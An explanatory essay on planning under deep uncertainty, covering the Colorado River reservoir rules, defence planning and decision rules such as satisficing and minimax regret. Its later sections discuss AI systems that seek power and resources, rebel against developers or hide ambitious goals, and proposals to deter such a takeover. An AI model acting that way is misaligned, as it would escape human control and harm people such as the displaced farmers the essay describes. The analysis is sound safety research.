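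Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that few pathways have been fully implemented. This is partly because the method is recent and many of the steps are decades away, so the Thames plan, for example, could not have been completed by now. But the obstacles they identify would not disappear with time. Most planning systems expect a fixed plan, decision-makers are reluctant to leave developers uncertain about future rules, and developers seeking immediate profits press politicians who face frequent elections. In the United States, courts have rejected adaptive water plans because agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties. In another case, officials who learned more about the uncertainties used them to justify a fixed solution.

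The reviewers are more positive about how pathways help people think, reporting that the method gives decision-makers confidence and reveals options planners had overlooked. They include two developers of DAPP, and they based this part largely on their own experience and workshops with users. This is reasonable evidence that people find the method helpful, but it does not show that their decisions turn out better.

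Funding is a further difficulty, because the later steps depend on future governments. The Dutch have done the most to address this through the Delta Programme, which has long-term funding and a basis in law, and reviews its progress every six years. Without such arrangements, people may have good reason to reject a flexible plan. When flood planners for New Zealand's Hutt River showed residents that decisions could be spread over time, the residents asked for the most drastic measure soon, including moving homes to give the river more room. Money was available then but might not be later, and the people who would have to move did not want years of uncertainty.

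## What have climate and defence planners chosen with these methods?

Robust plans can involve using less as well as building more. The Inland Empire water agency added recycling and storage, and London's planners intend to raise the Thames defences, while the Dutch combined a reserve of lake water with measures to save it. On the Colorado River, the strategies that protected the reservoirs in the most futures were mainly those that reduced how much water people took. Defence planners have gone further towards general-purpose capacity by preparing forces that could fight in many places against many opponents.

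### New rules for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its water collects in Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, then flows through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead supplies Mexico and the three states of the Lower Basin: Arizona, California and Nevada. Gardner (2026), in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, lists overallocation, thinner snowpack and greater evaporation in a warming climate among the reasons for the river's decline.

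The main rules for sharing shortages date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, published a draft review of possible replacements in January 2026 and a final version in July. It used DMDU methods in both, and had first brought them into its long-term planning in 2012 with RAND's help.

The Bureau of Reclamation did this partly because its streamflow predictions had improved only a little since it began investing heavily in them in 2004. The Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) adds that risk estimates can change greatly depending on which set of streamflows analysts assume, and that scientists disagree about which set is right. The Bureau also admits that its earlier probability estimates failed to convey the real danger and contributed to poor protection against the drought that began in 2000.

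The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (draft, January 2026) compares five alternatives, which differ mainly in how much water Lake Powell releases and how far deliveries from Lake Mead fall as the reservoirs drop. Under No Action, which the law requires as a comparison, the Bureau would return roughly to its pre-2007 practice. Basic Coordination covers what the Bureau could do without new agreements among water users. Supply Driven draws on proposals from the states and ties Lake Powell's releases to the river's average flow over the previous three years.

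The other two alternatives start cutting deliveries while the reservoirs are still fairly full. Under Enhanced Coordination, which draws on ideas from tribes and federal agencies, cuts begin once the two lakes together fall to 60 per cent of capacity. Under Maximum Operational Flexibility, based on a proposal from conservation groups, they begin once seven reservoirs together fall to 80 per cent.

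### Testing the alternatives in 1,200 futures

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how analysts assembled 400 possible sequences of streamflow. They took 36 from the river's record since 1988 and 64 from climate models. Another 100 combine a continued drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years. They made 50 by reshuffling reconstructed flows from a severe drought between 1576 and 1600. The last 150 use an older set of climate projections, rearranged to follow wet and dry spells in the reconstructed record.

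For the last two groups, an algorithm picked the sequences that differed most from those already in the set and from each other, which filled gaps in the range of conditions. The analysts then combined all 400 sequences with three possible starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures.

They measured each sequence by its natural flow at Lees Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam. Natural flow is what the river would carry if nobody upstream stored or used any water. The sequences average from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres.) The river has averaged 14.6 million since 1906, but only 12.4 million since 2000.

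The final set of 400 sequences leans towards dry conditions. In at least half of them, the driest decade is drier than any in the historical record. Before sampling from the older climate projections, the analysts removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences for being suspiciously wet, and they describe no similar filter for dry ones. Leaning dry is a reasonable choice because most research points to a drier future, but it affects every score calculated by counting futures.

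The Bureau's robustness score is the share of futures in which an alternative meets a fixed goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may be unable to send enough water downstream. The equivalent goal for Lake Mead is to stay above 975 feet, which is 25 feet above the level at which Hoover Dam stops generating power.

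The table shows the draft's results in millions of acre-feet. The cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico. For comparison, the Lower Basin and Mexico are normally due about 9 million acre-feet a year between them. The storage column gives the limit on how much saved water users could leave in the lakes for later.

| Alternative | Largest yearly cut | Limit on saved water | Lake Powell goal met | Lake Mead goal met |
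|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | no new scheme | 20% | 25% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | no new scheme | 25% | 58% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 11 | 24% | 71% or 80% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9 | 82% | 75% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8 | 87% | 79% |

Supply Driven has two scores for Lake Mead because the Bureau tested two ways of dividing the cuts. One takes water first from the users with the most recent water rights, and the other divides more of the cuts proportionally among users.

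Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility did well at both lakes, while Supply Driven did well only at Lake Mead. As in the Inland Empire study, these percentages are not chances of success.

The Bureau's second measure, vulnerability, depends less on the mix of futures. Bureau analysts used the trimming algorithm from Robust Decision Making to find the streamflow below which each alternative was likely to fail. They set each threshold so that about 90 per cent of the futures above it met the goal. For Lake Powell, the threshold for 20-year average flow was 13.9 million acre-feet a year under Supply Driven, 13.1 million under Basic Coordination, 9.7 million under Enhanced Coordination and 9.0 million under Maximum Operational Flexibility.

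The river averaged 12.7 million acre-feet a year over the 20 years to 2025. If the next 20 years are like the last 20, Lake Powell will probably drop below 3,500 feet at least once under Supply Driven or Basic Coordination. A state official who distrusts the Bureau's selection of futures can use this result more easily, because the official can compare the thresholds with the river's history.

### The plan the government adopted

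The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) adds a sixth alternative, which the Bureau prefers to the other five. It is a ten-year framework under which officials will normally write new operating rules every two years. It allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to the Lower Basin states' water, and releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year. The Bureau had originally wanted rules lasting about 20 years, but the seven states could not agree on any.

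The final scores are for 2027 to 2039 and come from 400 futures instead of 1,200. The second column gives the median planned cut in the driest group of futures, in millions of acre-feet a year. The last column gives the share of futures in which Lake Mead always stays high enough for the dam to physically deliver the water people are due.

| Alternative | Median cut, driest futures | Lake Powell goal met | Lake Mead goal met | No forced cuts |
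|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 41% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.5 | 19% | 62% | 68% |
| Supply Driven, by priority | 2.0 | 35% | 69% | 77% |
| Supply Driven, shared | 1.9 | 35% | 81% | 88% |
| Preferred framework | 2.1 | 58% | 72% | 95% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 3.1 | 94% | 77% | 94% |

Some scores changed a good deal between the draft and the final version. No Action's score for Lake Powell dropped from 20 per cent to 4, while Supply Driven's rose from 24 to 35 and overtook Basic Coordination's. The same two alternatives scored best for Lake Powell in both versions.

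The preferred framework is much less robust at Lake Powell than either of them. The Bureau defends it as a compromise. If the next decade is like the driest on record, the framework protects both lakes about as well as the most cautious alternatives, with smaller average cuts. It does less well than those alternatives in drier conditions. Under the framework, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less from 2027 to 2036, which is about 15 per cent below the record low of 11.8 million, set in 2012 to 2021. The Bureau expects the decade ending in 2026 to set a new low of about 11.5 million, which would narrow that margin.

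The framework's scores also call for more caution than the others. Officials haven't written most of the two-year rules yet, so the Bureau had to model a set they might adopt. If Lake Powell is heading below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000, the framework requires officials to consult on further action but doesn't commit them to a particular cut. It is therefore adaptive in a weaker sense than a pathway with fixed triggers, and a later government could make it more or less robust than the modelled version.

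According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the government adopted the framework and issued the first rules, for 2027 and 2028, on 21 August 2026. The Interior Department (2026) reported that both lakes had reached record lows in the preceding weeks. Together they held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

### Using less or storing more?

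The cuts in some alternatives look too small, and the Bureau of Reclamation's own results support that criticism. Under No Action, the median planned cut in the driest futures is 0.6 million acre-feet a year, but the median forced cut is another 1.5 million because Lake Mead is nearly empty. Users would lose roughly as much water as under the preferred framework, with less warning and no reserve left. A comment that the Environmental Defense Fund published on the draft similarly opposes continued reliance on temporary emergency action, and supports the use of DMDU methods because they do not assume that the river will soon recover.

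Larger cuts may not be enough either. In the driest futures, Lake Mead would be below 975 feet in 49 to 59 per cent of months even under the three most protective alternatives.

None of the alternatives involves building a new reservoir, though some would let users store more of the water they save. The scores for Lake Powell follow the size of the cuts much more closely than the size of these storage schemes. Supply Driven has one of the highest storage limits, 11 million acre-feet, but meets the Lake Powell goal in only 35 per cent of futures, while Maximum Operational Flexibility has a limit of 8 million and meets it in 94 per cent. The preferred framework also fits the pattern of smaller cuts and lower scores. It permits larger cuts than Enhanced Coordination, but its median cut in the driest futures is smaller and its score is lower.

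The two versions of Supply Driven have the same maximum cut and almost the same median cut, but the version that shares the cuts more evenly has a Lake Mead score of 81 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the other. The Bureau attributes this difference to how the division of cuts affects the amount of saved water people leave in the lake.

Some of Lake Powell's protection also comes from keeping water there that would otherwise flow to Lake Mead. In the driest futures, Enhanced Coordination releases a median of 5.1 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, compared with 6.0 million under Supply Driven. But Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility also leave the most water in the two lakes combined, so this shift between the lakes cannot be the whole explanation.

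The alternatives differ in several ways at once, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of each rule. Still, they suggest that robustness came mostly from using less water, which also left larger reserves. The most robust strategies reduced demand early, so the region was less exposed to a dry decade and had more stored water to use if one came.

The states would bear these cuts very unequally. In the driest futures, the preferred framework would take a median of 53 per cent of Arizona's normal share and 36 per cent of Nevada's, but only 10 per cent of California's, because Arizona has a weaker legal claim in a shortage. Enhanced Coordination would take a third from each. Snider (2026), *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona*, reports that Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, calls such cuts unacceptable and that the state's chief negotiator says it could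 still go to court. California's negotiator argues that upstream states should give up water too.

The dispute shows a limit of these methods, which are meant for people who disagree about the future. The states disagree about who should give up water, and they would still disagree if everyone knew exactly how much rain was coming. Snider concludes that the framework divides the dispute into smaller parts without settling it.

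### Planning for many wars

Defence planners also choose between preparing for one expected future and preparing for many. In the 1990s the Pentagon sized American forces largely for two regional wars at nearly the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, thought such detailed scenarios gave planners false confidence. A force might easily win the war described in the official scenario but do badly if it had less warning or an ally refused to let it use a base.

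Davis proposed capabilities-based planning instead, and set it out in a 2002 RAND report, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. Planners begin with what forces may have to do, such as halting an armoured invasion. They test different ways of doing this against many combinations of warning time, enemy strength and help from allies, to find the conditions in which each fails. They then choose a mix of options they can afford. The method is similar to Robust Decision Making, which other RAND analysts were developing in the same period.

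Davis's definition includes a budget, which it needs because planners could otherwise justify almost any purchase by listing things that might go wrong. With a fixed budget, preparing for one more kind of war means being less ready for another.

In its 2001 defence review, the Pentagon officially adopted a capabilities-based approach, telling planners to think more about how an enemy might fight than about who or where the enemy might be. By 2018 it was again focusing on specific threats, and its National Defense Strategy that year put competition with China and Russia first.

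Munitions stocks are a good example of the problem, because a factory may need years to replace what a war uses in weeks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has $400 million to spend on two weapons. A long-range missile costs $1 million and can hit any target. A bomb costs $100,000, but aircraft can drop it only where there are no working air defences. The war the country expects has 200 defended targets and 2,000 undefended ones. Another possible war has 400 targets, all defended.

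| Stock | Targets hit in the expected war | Targets hit in the other war |
|---|---|---|
| 200 missiles, 2,000 bombs | 100% | 50% |
| 300 missiles, 1,000 bombs | 59% | 75% |
| 400 missiles, no bombs | 18% | 100% |

Planners who prepared only for the expected war would buy the first stock. If they needed to hit at least 55 per cent of targets in either war, they would have to buy the second, which also has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. This robust choice contains more of the versatile weapon but fewer weapons in total. It gives up 41 percentage points of performance in the expected war, so its value depends on how seriously planners take the other war.

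In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), RAND applied Robust Decision Making to a real planning problem, the mix of munitions that aircraft use against ground targets. The study was a demonstration of how the method could make defence plans less dependent on a few scenarios, so it is better evidence that analysts can use the method on such a problem than that armed forces buy different weapons because of it.

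### When the future reacts to the plan

When a country buys missiles, a rival may respond by buying more, whereas Arizona's drought preparations do not reduce the flow of the Colorado River. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for the problem that one state's efforts to make itself safer can make others feel less safe, and their response may leave everyone worse off. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

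Forces built for many contingencies are likely to do badly on the second point. Border fortifications are of little use for an invasion. A capabilities-based planner would want long-range missiles, transport aircraft and mobile troops because they are useful in many wars, but these include wars the country might start. A rival cannot see which contingencies the planners had in mind. Even if it believes their intentions are peaceful now, it has to consider what a later government could do with the same forces.

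Most robustness studies test every plan against the same set of futures. If planners assume that a rival's forces will be the same whichever plan they choose, they will overestimate the benefit of buying more weapons, because they leave out the weapons the rival would buy in reply. They could include the rival's reaction as another uncertainty, or compare options by how threatening they look as well as by how effective they would be in combat. A slightly less capable force that is plainly defensive might then be the more robust choice.

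### Do the methods lead to better results?

There is some evidence that DMDU methods change the plans people make. The Bureau of Reclamation and a partner company built a website where anyone could design rules for the Colorado River and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, which scored highest for Lake Powell. It also helped federal agencies set the goals behind Enhanced Coordination. Without the tool, the government might have had a weaker set of options, although it adopted neither of these two.

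Nobody can yet say whether the river will be in better condition as a result. The reservoirs were still operating under the 2007 rules and later drought agreements when they reached record lows in August 2026, so those levels are not evidence against DMDU methods. They do show that using these methods in a study, as the Bureau did in 2012, is not enough to protect a reservoir. The Bureau describes its 2026 review as the first use of DMDU in an actual decision on the Colorado that covers so many different interests.

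Even in 2036 it will be hard to tell whether the method helped, because the Colorado River will have followed only one of the 400 sequences. Almost any rules will look good if the next ten years are wet, and even a well-chosen plan may fail if they are drier than anything in the record. To judge the method, researchers would need to know what the government would have done without it.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can give different information to similar groups. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. Participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty to one group as a set of scenarios and to the other as a forecast. The two groups explored the options in similar ways,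 but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that performed well across the whole range of futures, seemingly mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

This is useful evidence that how analysts present uncertainty affects what people choose. It does not show that the people who saw scenarios chose better, because that depends on how likely the bad futures were. The participants were also advising on a simulated fishery and had nothing to lose, unlike the farmers and cities that would have to give up water.

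Researchers could learn more by testing the methods on past decisions. They could give two teams the information that Colorado River planners had in 2007, and ask one to write rules using DMDU methods and the other to write rules that maximise expected utility. They could then simulate both sets of rules with the river flows that followed. The teams would have to know nothing about the later drought, which would be difficult to arrange, and one river would not be enough. But tests across many rivers and decades would compare the methods by their results in conditions the planners had not chosen.

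## Would an agent using these rules spread its bets, duplicate and hold reserves?

An agent that does not know which future is coming can protect itself in several ways. Hedging means dividing resources among options that do well in different futures, as when a farmer plants one crop that needs rain and another that tolerates drought. Redundancy means keeping several means to the same end, so that if one fails another still works, as when a hospital has two generators. Broad capacity means having resources or abilities that the agent can put to many uses once it knows which future it faces, such as money in the bank or the long-range missile, which could hit the targets in either war.

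Each of these precautions has a drawback. An agent that hedges will have some of its resources in the wrong place, and a backup does nothing unless something else fails. General-purpose equipment usually costs more than equipment built for one job, or does the job less well. Only some of these precautions give an agent a reason to acquire more resources. The farmer can hedge by dividing land the farm already has, but has to acquire each extra generator or pound in the bank.

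### Ten units and three futures

Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide among two projects and a reserve. Project A pays 3 per unit in future 1 and nothing otherwise. Project B pays 3 per unit in future 2 and nothing otherwise. The reserve pays 1.2 per unit in every future, including future 3, in which both projects fail. All the figures are invented. If a, b and r are the units in A, B and the reserve, the payoffs are:

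future 1: 3a + 1.2r

future 2: 3b + 1.2r

future 3: 1.2r

An agent that maximises expected value needs a probability for each future. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a unit in A is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a unit in B is worth 0.9, and a unit in reserve is worth 1.2, so the agent puts everything in A. If the three futures are equally likely, a unit in either project is worth only 1, so the agent puts everything in reserve.

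A maximin agent plans for future 3 because no other future yields less. Only the reserve yields anything there, so the agent puts all 10 units in reserve and guarantees itself 12.

An agent using minimax regret compares its payoff in each future with the best possible one, which is 30 in future 1, 30 in future 2 and 12 in future 3. Dividing the units equally between the projects pays 15, 15 and 0, so the regrets are 15, 15 and 12. A reserve would increase the largest regret, because moving one unit from each project into it loses 3 and gains only 2.4 in each of futures 1 and 2. The agent therefore splits its units 5 and 5, much as Manski's government divided its population, and keeps no reserve. It gets nothing in future 3, but its regret there is only 12 because no choice could have earned more.

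A robust satisficer tries to reach a required payoff in as many futures as possible, so its choice depends on the requirement:

- If it needs 10, it can succeed in all three futures by keeping at least 10 ÷ 1.2 = 8.33 units in reserve. The rest can go anywhere.
- If it needs 15, future 3 is hopeless, since the reserve can pay at most 12. The payoffs in futures 1 and 2 add up to 30 − 0.6r, so both can reach 15 only if the reserve is empty and the projects get 5 units each.
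- If it needs 20, it cannot succeed in both of those futures, because that would take a total of 40. It has to back one project and accept failure in the other two futures.

| Rule | A | B | Reserve | Payoffs in futures 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30, 0, 0 |
| Expected value (equal odds) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12, 12, 12 |
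| Minimax regret | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15, 15, 0 |
| Satisficing at 10 (one of several choices) | 1.67 | 0 | 8.33 | 15, 10, 10 |
| Satisficing at 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15, 15, 0 |
| Satisficing at 20 (one of several choices) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30, 0, 0 |

An agent using the same satisficing rule switches from saving to hedging to gambling as the requirement rises from 10 to 20, so knowing that it is planning for deep uncertainty is not enough to predict what it will do with its resources.

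Holding reserves is also consistent with maximising expected value. An ordinary maximiser puts everything in reserve whenever neither future 1 nor future 2 has a probability above 40 per cent, because a unit in A or B then has an expected payoff of at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which a unit in reserve pays anyway. Even with the first set of probabilities, it would hold reserves if extra payoff mattered less to it as the total grew. If its utility is the logarithm of the payoff, its best choice is 1.67 units in A and 8.33 in reserve, which also satisfies a requirement of 10.

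The number of possible futures matters too. If we add a fourth future, and a project C that pays 3 per unit only there, an equal split among the three projects pays 10 in each future where a project succeeds, while a full reserve still pays 12 everywhere. The minimax-regret agent moves everything into the reserve, because the reserve's largest regret is 18, compared with 20 for the equal split. An agent that can imagine many futures has to divide a hedge among more projects, but a reserve that works in all of them is as useful as before. This favours broad capacity in very uncertain conditions, as long as the reserve keeps its value in the futures the agent adds.

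### Backups and shared causes of failure

The value of redundancy depends on how often the duplicates fail together. Suppose a town needs at least one working pump during a flood, and each pump fails at most 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that three pumps all fail is at most 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the town has a working pump at least 97.3 per cent of the time. The town needs only an upper limit on the failure rate to calculate this, which makes redundancy attractive when probabilities are poorly known.

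The calculation holds only if the pumps fail independently, which is harder to check. If every failure comes from a power cut that stops all the pumps, ten pumps are no more reliable than one. In the table, power cuts stop every pump in 10 per cent of floods, and each pump's own faults bring its total failure rate to 30 per cent.

| Electric pumps | At least one works, failures independent | At least one works, with power cuts |
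|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 89.8% |

Power cuts stop all the electric pumps at once, so however many there are, the chance that at least one works is at most 90 per cent. With two electric pumps and a diesel one, which also fails 30 per cent of the time but for unrelated reasons, the chance is 95.7 per cent. An agent worried about surprises should therefore prefer different means to more copies of the same one.

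The number of backups the town buys again depends on its rule. Suppose a flood without a working pump would cost £10 million, each pump costs £500,000, and planners assume that each pump has exactly a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The first pump reduces the expected damage by £7 million, the second by £2.1 million, the third by £630,000 and the fourth by £189,000. Planners who maximise expected value buy three. Maximin planners who think all the pumps might fail buy none, because extra pumps add to the cost without reducing the damage in the worst case. They would buy three only if they could rule out more than two failures at once and thought protection was worth the price. Extreme caution can therefore lead to less redundancy than ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

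### Does "good enough" limit how much an agent acquires?

Satisficing may not limit how much an agent acquires. Herbert Simon's satisficer stops searching when it finds an acceptable option, and an agent that needs only 10 has no obvious use for 1,000. But robust satisficers, as Schwartz and colleagues describe them, settle for a modest result and then try to make it as secure as possible, which could take more resources.

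In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim gives the rule for robustness as "bigger is better". In one example, a town plans to release waste into a river and wants an alarm if too much biomass builds up downstream. Monitoring stations measure the biomass density at points along the river, but the density could be higher between stations than at any of them. Adding stations shortens the gaps, so the town can tolerate a larger error in its estimate of how sharply the density changes along the river. In Ben-Haim's formula, each extra station adds the same amount of robustness. More stations are therefore always better, even though the requirement never changes, because the formula leaves out their cost.

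Reserves can work the same way, depending on what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose it needs 10 and expects each unit of reserve to be worth 1.2. If it is unsure how much it will need, its robustness is the extra need it could meet, 1.2 × reserve − 10, which grows without limit as the reserve grows. If it is unsure what the reserve will be worth, its robustness is the drop in value per unit that it could absorb, 1.2 − 10 ÷ reserve, which stays below 1.2 however large the reserve is.

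| Reserve | Extra need it could meet | Drop in payoff per unit it could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 110 | 1.10 |

Ben-Haim's formula for investments with uncertain returns follows the pattern in the last column. A larger budget makes a given return more robust, but each addition helps less. An agent that holds only one currency has no protection if that currency becomes worthless, however much it holds, so it would do better to hold something else as well. But if extra units are free, more is better in both columns, and an agent that only maximised robustness would have no reason to stop acquiring them.

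In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are really 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check would be much less useful than the one before, but if checking had no downside for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks. Bostrom adds that an AI could also use resources for backup systems and defences.

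In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies the argument to an AI that wants at least a million paperclips. An essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes his central step: a sensible AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because its only evidence is what it perceives, so it should keep making paperclips in case it had fallen short.

Bostrom's AI maximises the probability of achieving a modest goal, while an info-gap planner maximises the error that a modest goal can survive. Both have a limited goal but always want more assurance of reaching it. This is a good objection to the idea that modest goals are enough to make an agent modest, though it does not apply to Simon's kind of satisficer.

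### Costs and opposition

The argument holds only if the agent gives up nothing it cares about to get extra resources. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the paperclip maker, the first count has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of error. The first check is worth 9, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If each check uses resources worth 0.5 to the paperclip maker, it stops after two.

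Bostrom accepts that an agent without cheap technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, and that competition from equally powerful agents could have the same effect. But he expects the effort required to fall steeply for an advanced AI without rivals, because a single spacecraft that could copy itself might gather resources across much of the universe. He also argues that impatience would not stop such an AI, because if it cares less about resources it will obtain in the distant future, it also cares less about the effort of obtaining them then. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his later book, offers a more hopeful view of short time horizons, which make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable than direct work on the task.

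The reply from cost is incomplete because an agent counts only losses that affect its own goal. If the paperclip-making AI builds computers on farmland, the farmers lose their living, but the AI has no reason to count that loss unless its designers gave it one or the farmers can force it to compensate them.

Acquiring resources can also put the goal itself at risk. After two checks, the chance of error is 1 in 10,000. If the AI had to seize a power station to run a third, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would respond by destroying the paperclips, the check would make success less likely. This reply holds even when resources are free. It applies most strongly to an agent that already has nearly everything it wants, since such an agent has the least to gain from a confrontation.

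Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) turns this idea into a proposal for training AI. Developers would train an AI to value each extra dollar less than the one before, and pay it for its work. The running example gives wealth of w dollars a utility of:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI always prefers more money to less, but its utility can never go above 1, so owning the whole universe is worth barely more to it than a few hundred dollars. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that there is a 51 per cent chance its developers would keep a promise to pay it. Rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. A promise of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.9806, or just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates.

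Forethought acknowledges that this would not restrain an AI that was almost certain of winning. Caution might even count slightly in favour of a takeover, because an AI in control could shield its projects from unpredictable events. Forethought calculates that a slightly larger payment would outweigh this. A more basic limit is that the AI has to compare the probability of payment with the probability of a successful rebellion. An agent under deep uncertainty may not have either probability, and then its choice depends on which of the earlier rules it uses.

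Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes the related proposal that developers give an AI the unintended things it wants when these are easy to provide, such as a high score for each task, as long as they do not catch it behaving dangerously. The AI would then have less to gain by seizing them. But if it is also hiding an ambitious goal, meeting its easily satisfied wants may leave it freer to pursue that goal. The same weakness would apply to any satisficer with several goals.

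### Stopping at a set level of assurance

Designers could instead set a level of certainty that is enough for the agent. If the paperclip maker needed to be only 99.5 per cent sure, it would stop after one check, even if a second would use no resources. The IEET essay considers a 95 per cent threshold and reports Bostrom's answer that an AI might reach it in a way no human would have chosen. He is right that a threshold does not rule out bad methods, but it does remove the agent's reason for endless checking.

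*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) argues that an AI that aims only to reach a threshold may not stay that way. If it can rewrite itself, it might find that the easiest way to reach its target is to become a maximiser, since a maximiser would do at least as well. A reader of the post gave an example in which Sally needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. A coin toss gives her either 8 paperclips or an offer of 9, which she can refuse to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she made herself a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9, and her expected prize would be (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9.

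Other readers objected that Sally needs to change only because she judges each move separately, and that she could instead commit to refusing the first prize and remain a satisficer. They also pointed out that a satisficer already above its target gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. These objections weaken Armstrong's claim that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers. But a satisficer is still indifferent among plans that are good enough, and some of those plans may involve acquiring far more than it needs.

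Choosing at random among acceptable plans does not solve this, because accepting less than the best does not by itself make an agent less likely to end up where it has more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example with three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. One route leads to a choice of two outcomes and another leads to the third. The satisficer in the example accepts anything worth at least 3 and picks at random among the acceptable outcomes. Averaged over the six possible orders, it takes the route with two outcomes two thirds of the time, exactly as often as an agent that always picks the best outcome.

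Designers can supply a better tie-breaker. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim to keep the expected total of some quantity within a set range, then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the actions that do so. An upper limit makes overshooting a failure, so an agent with a target of 9 to 11 paperclips would have a reason not to build a paperclip maximiser. The safety criteria are essential because a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million paperclips also meets that target, with an expected total of 10.

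The target also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that settles on an action that meets its target, if such an action exists. If the target is too high, the agent never settles and keeps trying actions it has rarely used. A demand for 99.99 per cent assurance could have the same effect in the town with electric pumps, where no number of pumps gives more than 90 per cent.

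Planners who use info-gap theory can set a limit in the same way. Ben-Haim says that more robustness is better, but his river example also lets the town decide in advance how much it demands. If it demands 0.5, it installs just enough stations to be safe even if the density changes 50 per cent more sharply than estimated. An agent built to meet a demanded level of robustness with the fewest resources would stop acquiring them when it reached that level, but it would start again if it discovered a new way to fail. In the allocation problem, a satisficer that needs 10 can stop at 8.33 units of reserve, but if it learned of a future in which each unit yielded only 0.6, it would need 16.67 units, more than it has.

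## When would such an agent pay to keep a choice open?

A reserve is valuable partly because its owner can see what happens before deciding how to spend it. Option value is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more. An agent can keep a choice open by postponing a project and giving up the early income, or by paying extra for a design that it can change. How much it should pay depends on what it expects to learn and on its decision rule. Some cautious rules favour paying a great deal, while others favour paying nothing.

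### Decisions that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about wild land, and Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. A government that leaves the land alone now can decide again later, when it knows more about the benefits of each choice. If it develops the land now, it cannot change its mind later, because it cannot restore the wilderness.

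Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a common mistake in such cases. Analysts calculate the average future benefit of developing and of preserving, and assume the government will get the larger of the two. Fisher admits to having done this himself. But a government that waits can pick whichever choice turns out better, so analysts should find the best result in each future first and then take the average. The difference is the option value:

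option value = average of the best results − best of the average results

This kind of option value is never negative, because the best choice in each future is at least as good in that future as any choice fixed in advance. The agent does not have to dislike risk for the value to exist. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more before taking that step. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) adds that some standard conclusions change when the government can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

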